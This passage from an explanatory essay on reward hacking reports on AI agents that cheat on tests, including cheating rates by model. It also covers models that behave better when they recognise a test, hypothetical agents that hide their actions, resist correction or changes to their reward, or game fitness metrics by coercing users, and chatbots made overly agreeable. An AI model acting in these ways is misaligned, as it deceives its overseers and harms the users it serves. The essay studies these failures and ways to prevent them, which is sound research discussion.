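Cheating doesn't always lead to broader misalignment. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom tried to reproduce the effect at the UK AI Security Institute with open models. The models cheated consistently but, as the title indicates, showed only some of the broader misalignment. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes a case of cheating without serious misalignment.

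Current models differ greatly in how often they cheat. The security startup Gray Swan tested agents in 25 scenarios. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least often, 0.8% of the time. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 each cheated 4.1% of the time. Several models from other companies, including Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, cheated at least 10% of the time.

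The lowest rates suggest that developers can train capable agents that rarely cheat. But an agent that cheats on 0.8% of its opportunities has a 55% chance of cheating at least once in 100 independent opportunities. A reward-seeking model may also behave better in a test than elsewhere if it recognises the test and works out what the testers want. Højmark and colleagues saw some models do this in their own experiments.

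Developers can fix the flawed tests, or they can reward how a model reaches an answer. *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior* (Booth, 2026) describes an experiment in which the company Goodfire gave models maths puzzles and a file of answers that it told them not to open. Ordinary training rewarded correct answers, and the models learned to look in the file almost every time.

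Goodfire then used a probe to detect signs of cheating inside the network and penalised the model for them. The company says this sharply reduced the problem, but it has tried the method only on models about 1/300 the size of the leading ones, and a model might still learn to cheat in ways the probe misses.

### Can user feedback correct the reward?

Silver and Sutton argue for learning from experience and propose rewards based on measurements of the world. If a user asks a health assistant to improve their fitness, the reward might combine heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken. Byrnes objects that this leaves the main problem unsolved, because an agent could raise all these numbers in ways that nobody wants. It could attach the user's step counter to a paint shaker, drug the user to increase their hours of sleep, or force them to exercise.

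Silver and Sutton sketch a partial answer, in which a neural network chooses and combines the measurements to suit the user's goal, and the user's satisfaction adjusts that network over time. If the step count rises but the user reports feeling worse, the network can give steps less weight. A small amount of human feedback could therefore guide a large amount of learning from measurements and correct a badly chosen reward.

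This would be better than a fixed reward, and it resembles how developers already work. They train an agent, see what it does, change the reward and try again. Byrnes agrees that this works today and expects it to keep working for a while. But an agent that plans well enough will treat a likely correction as an obstacle to its plan, and may hide what it is doing.

An agent can also raise measured satisfaction in the wrong way. Booth notes that training on users' approval has already made some chatbots too agreeable.

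Even a well-chosen reward may not become the agent's goal. Byrnes gives the example of a person who refuses an addictive drug because taking it conflicts with their learned values, even though their brain would reward it. Some people with addictions take medicines that block the reward. An artificial agent might similarly resist a change to its reward function because it conflicts with what the agent has already learned to value.

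Byrnes concludes that a powerful agent of this kind would, by default, be indifferent to people and cooperate only while that served its own goals. This is a prediction about future agents that learn mainly from reward, and no experiment has tested it. The o3 results support a more limited worry that if a model behaves well because it expects someone to grade it, users' feedback may improve its behaviour only where it expects feedback.

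### Teaching reasons and examples of good conduct

There is also evidence that training can instil good conduct that carries over to new situations. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic trained older Claude models to advise people who faced ethical dilemmas. The models' rate of misbehaviour then fell to about zero in a separate test, where they faced fictional dilemmas themselves. It also helped to train models on documents about Claude's constitution, which sets out how the model should act and why, and on stories about AI systems that behave well.

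Training on cases that closely resembled the test was less useful, because it improved the models' scores on that test but not in separate audits. We would expect this if narrow examples fit many different goals, as the cheapest flights did, while reasons and examples from other settings rule out more of the unwanted goals.

A reward-seeking model could instead learn from the same material that its graders currently want good conduct. Højmark and colleagues cite earlier work in which training against deceptive behaviour carried over significantly less well when the model was more aware of its graders. To check for this with Højmark and colleagues' method, researchers could teach a well-behaved model that its grader rewards misconduct, then see whether its behaviour changes.
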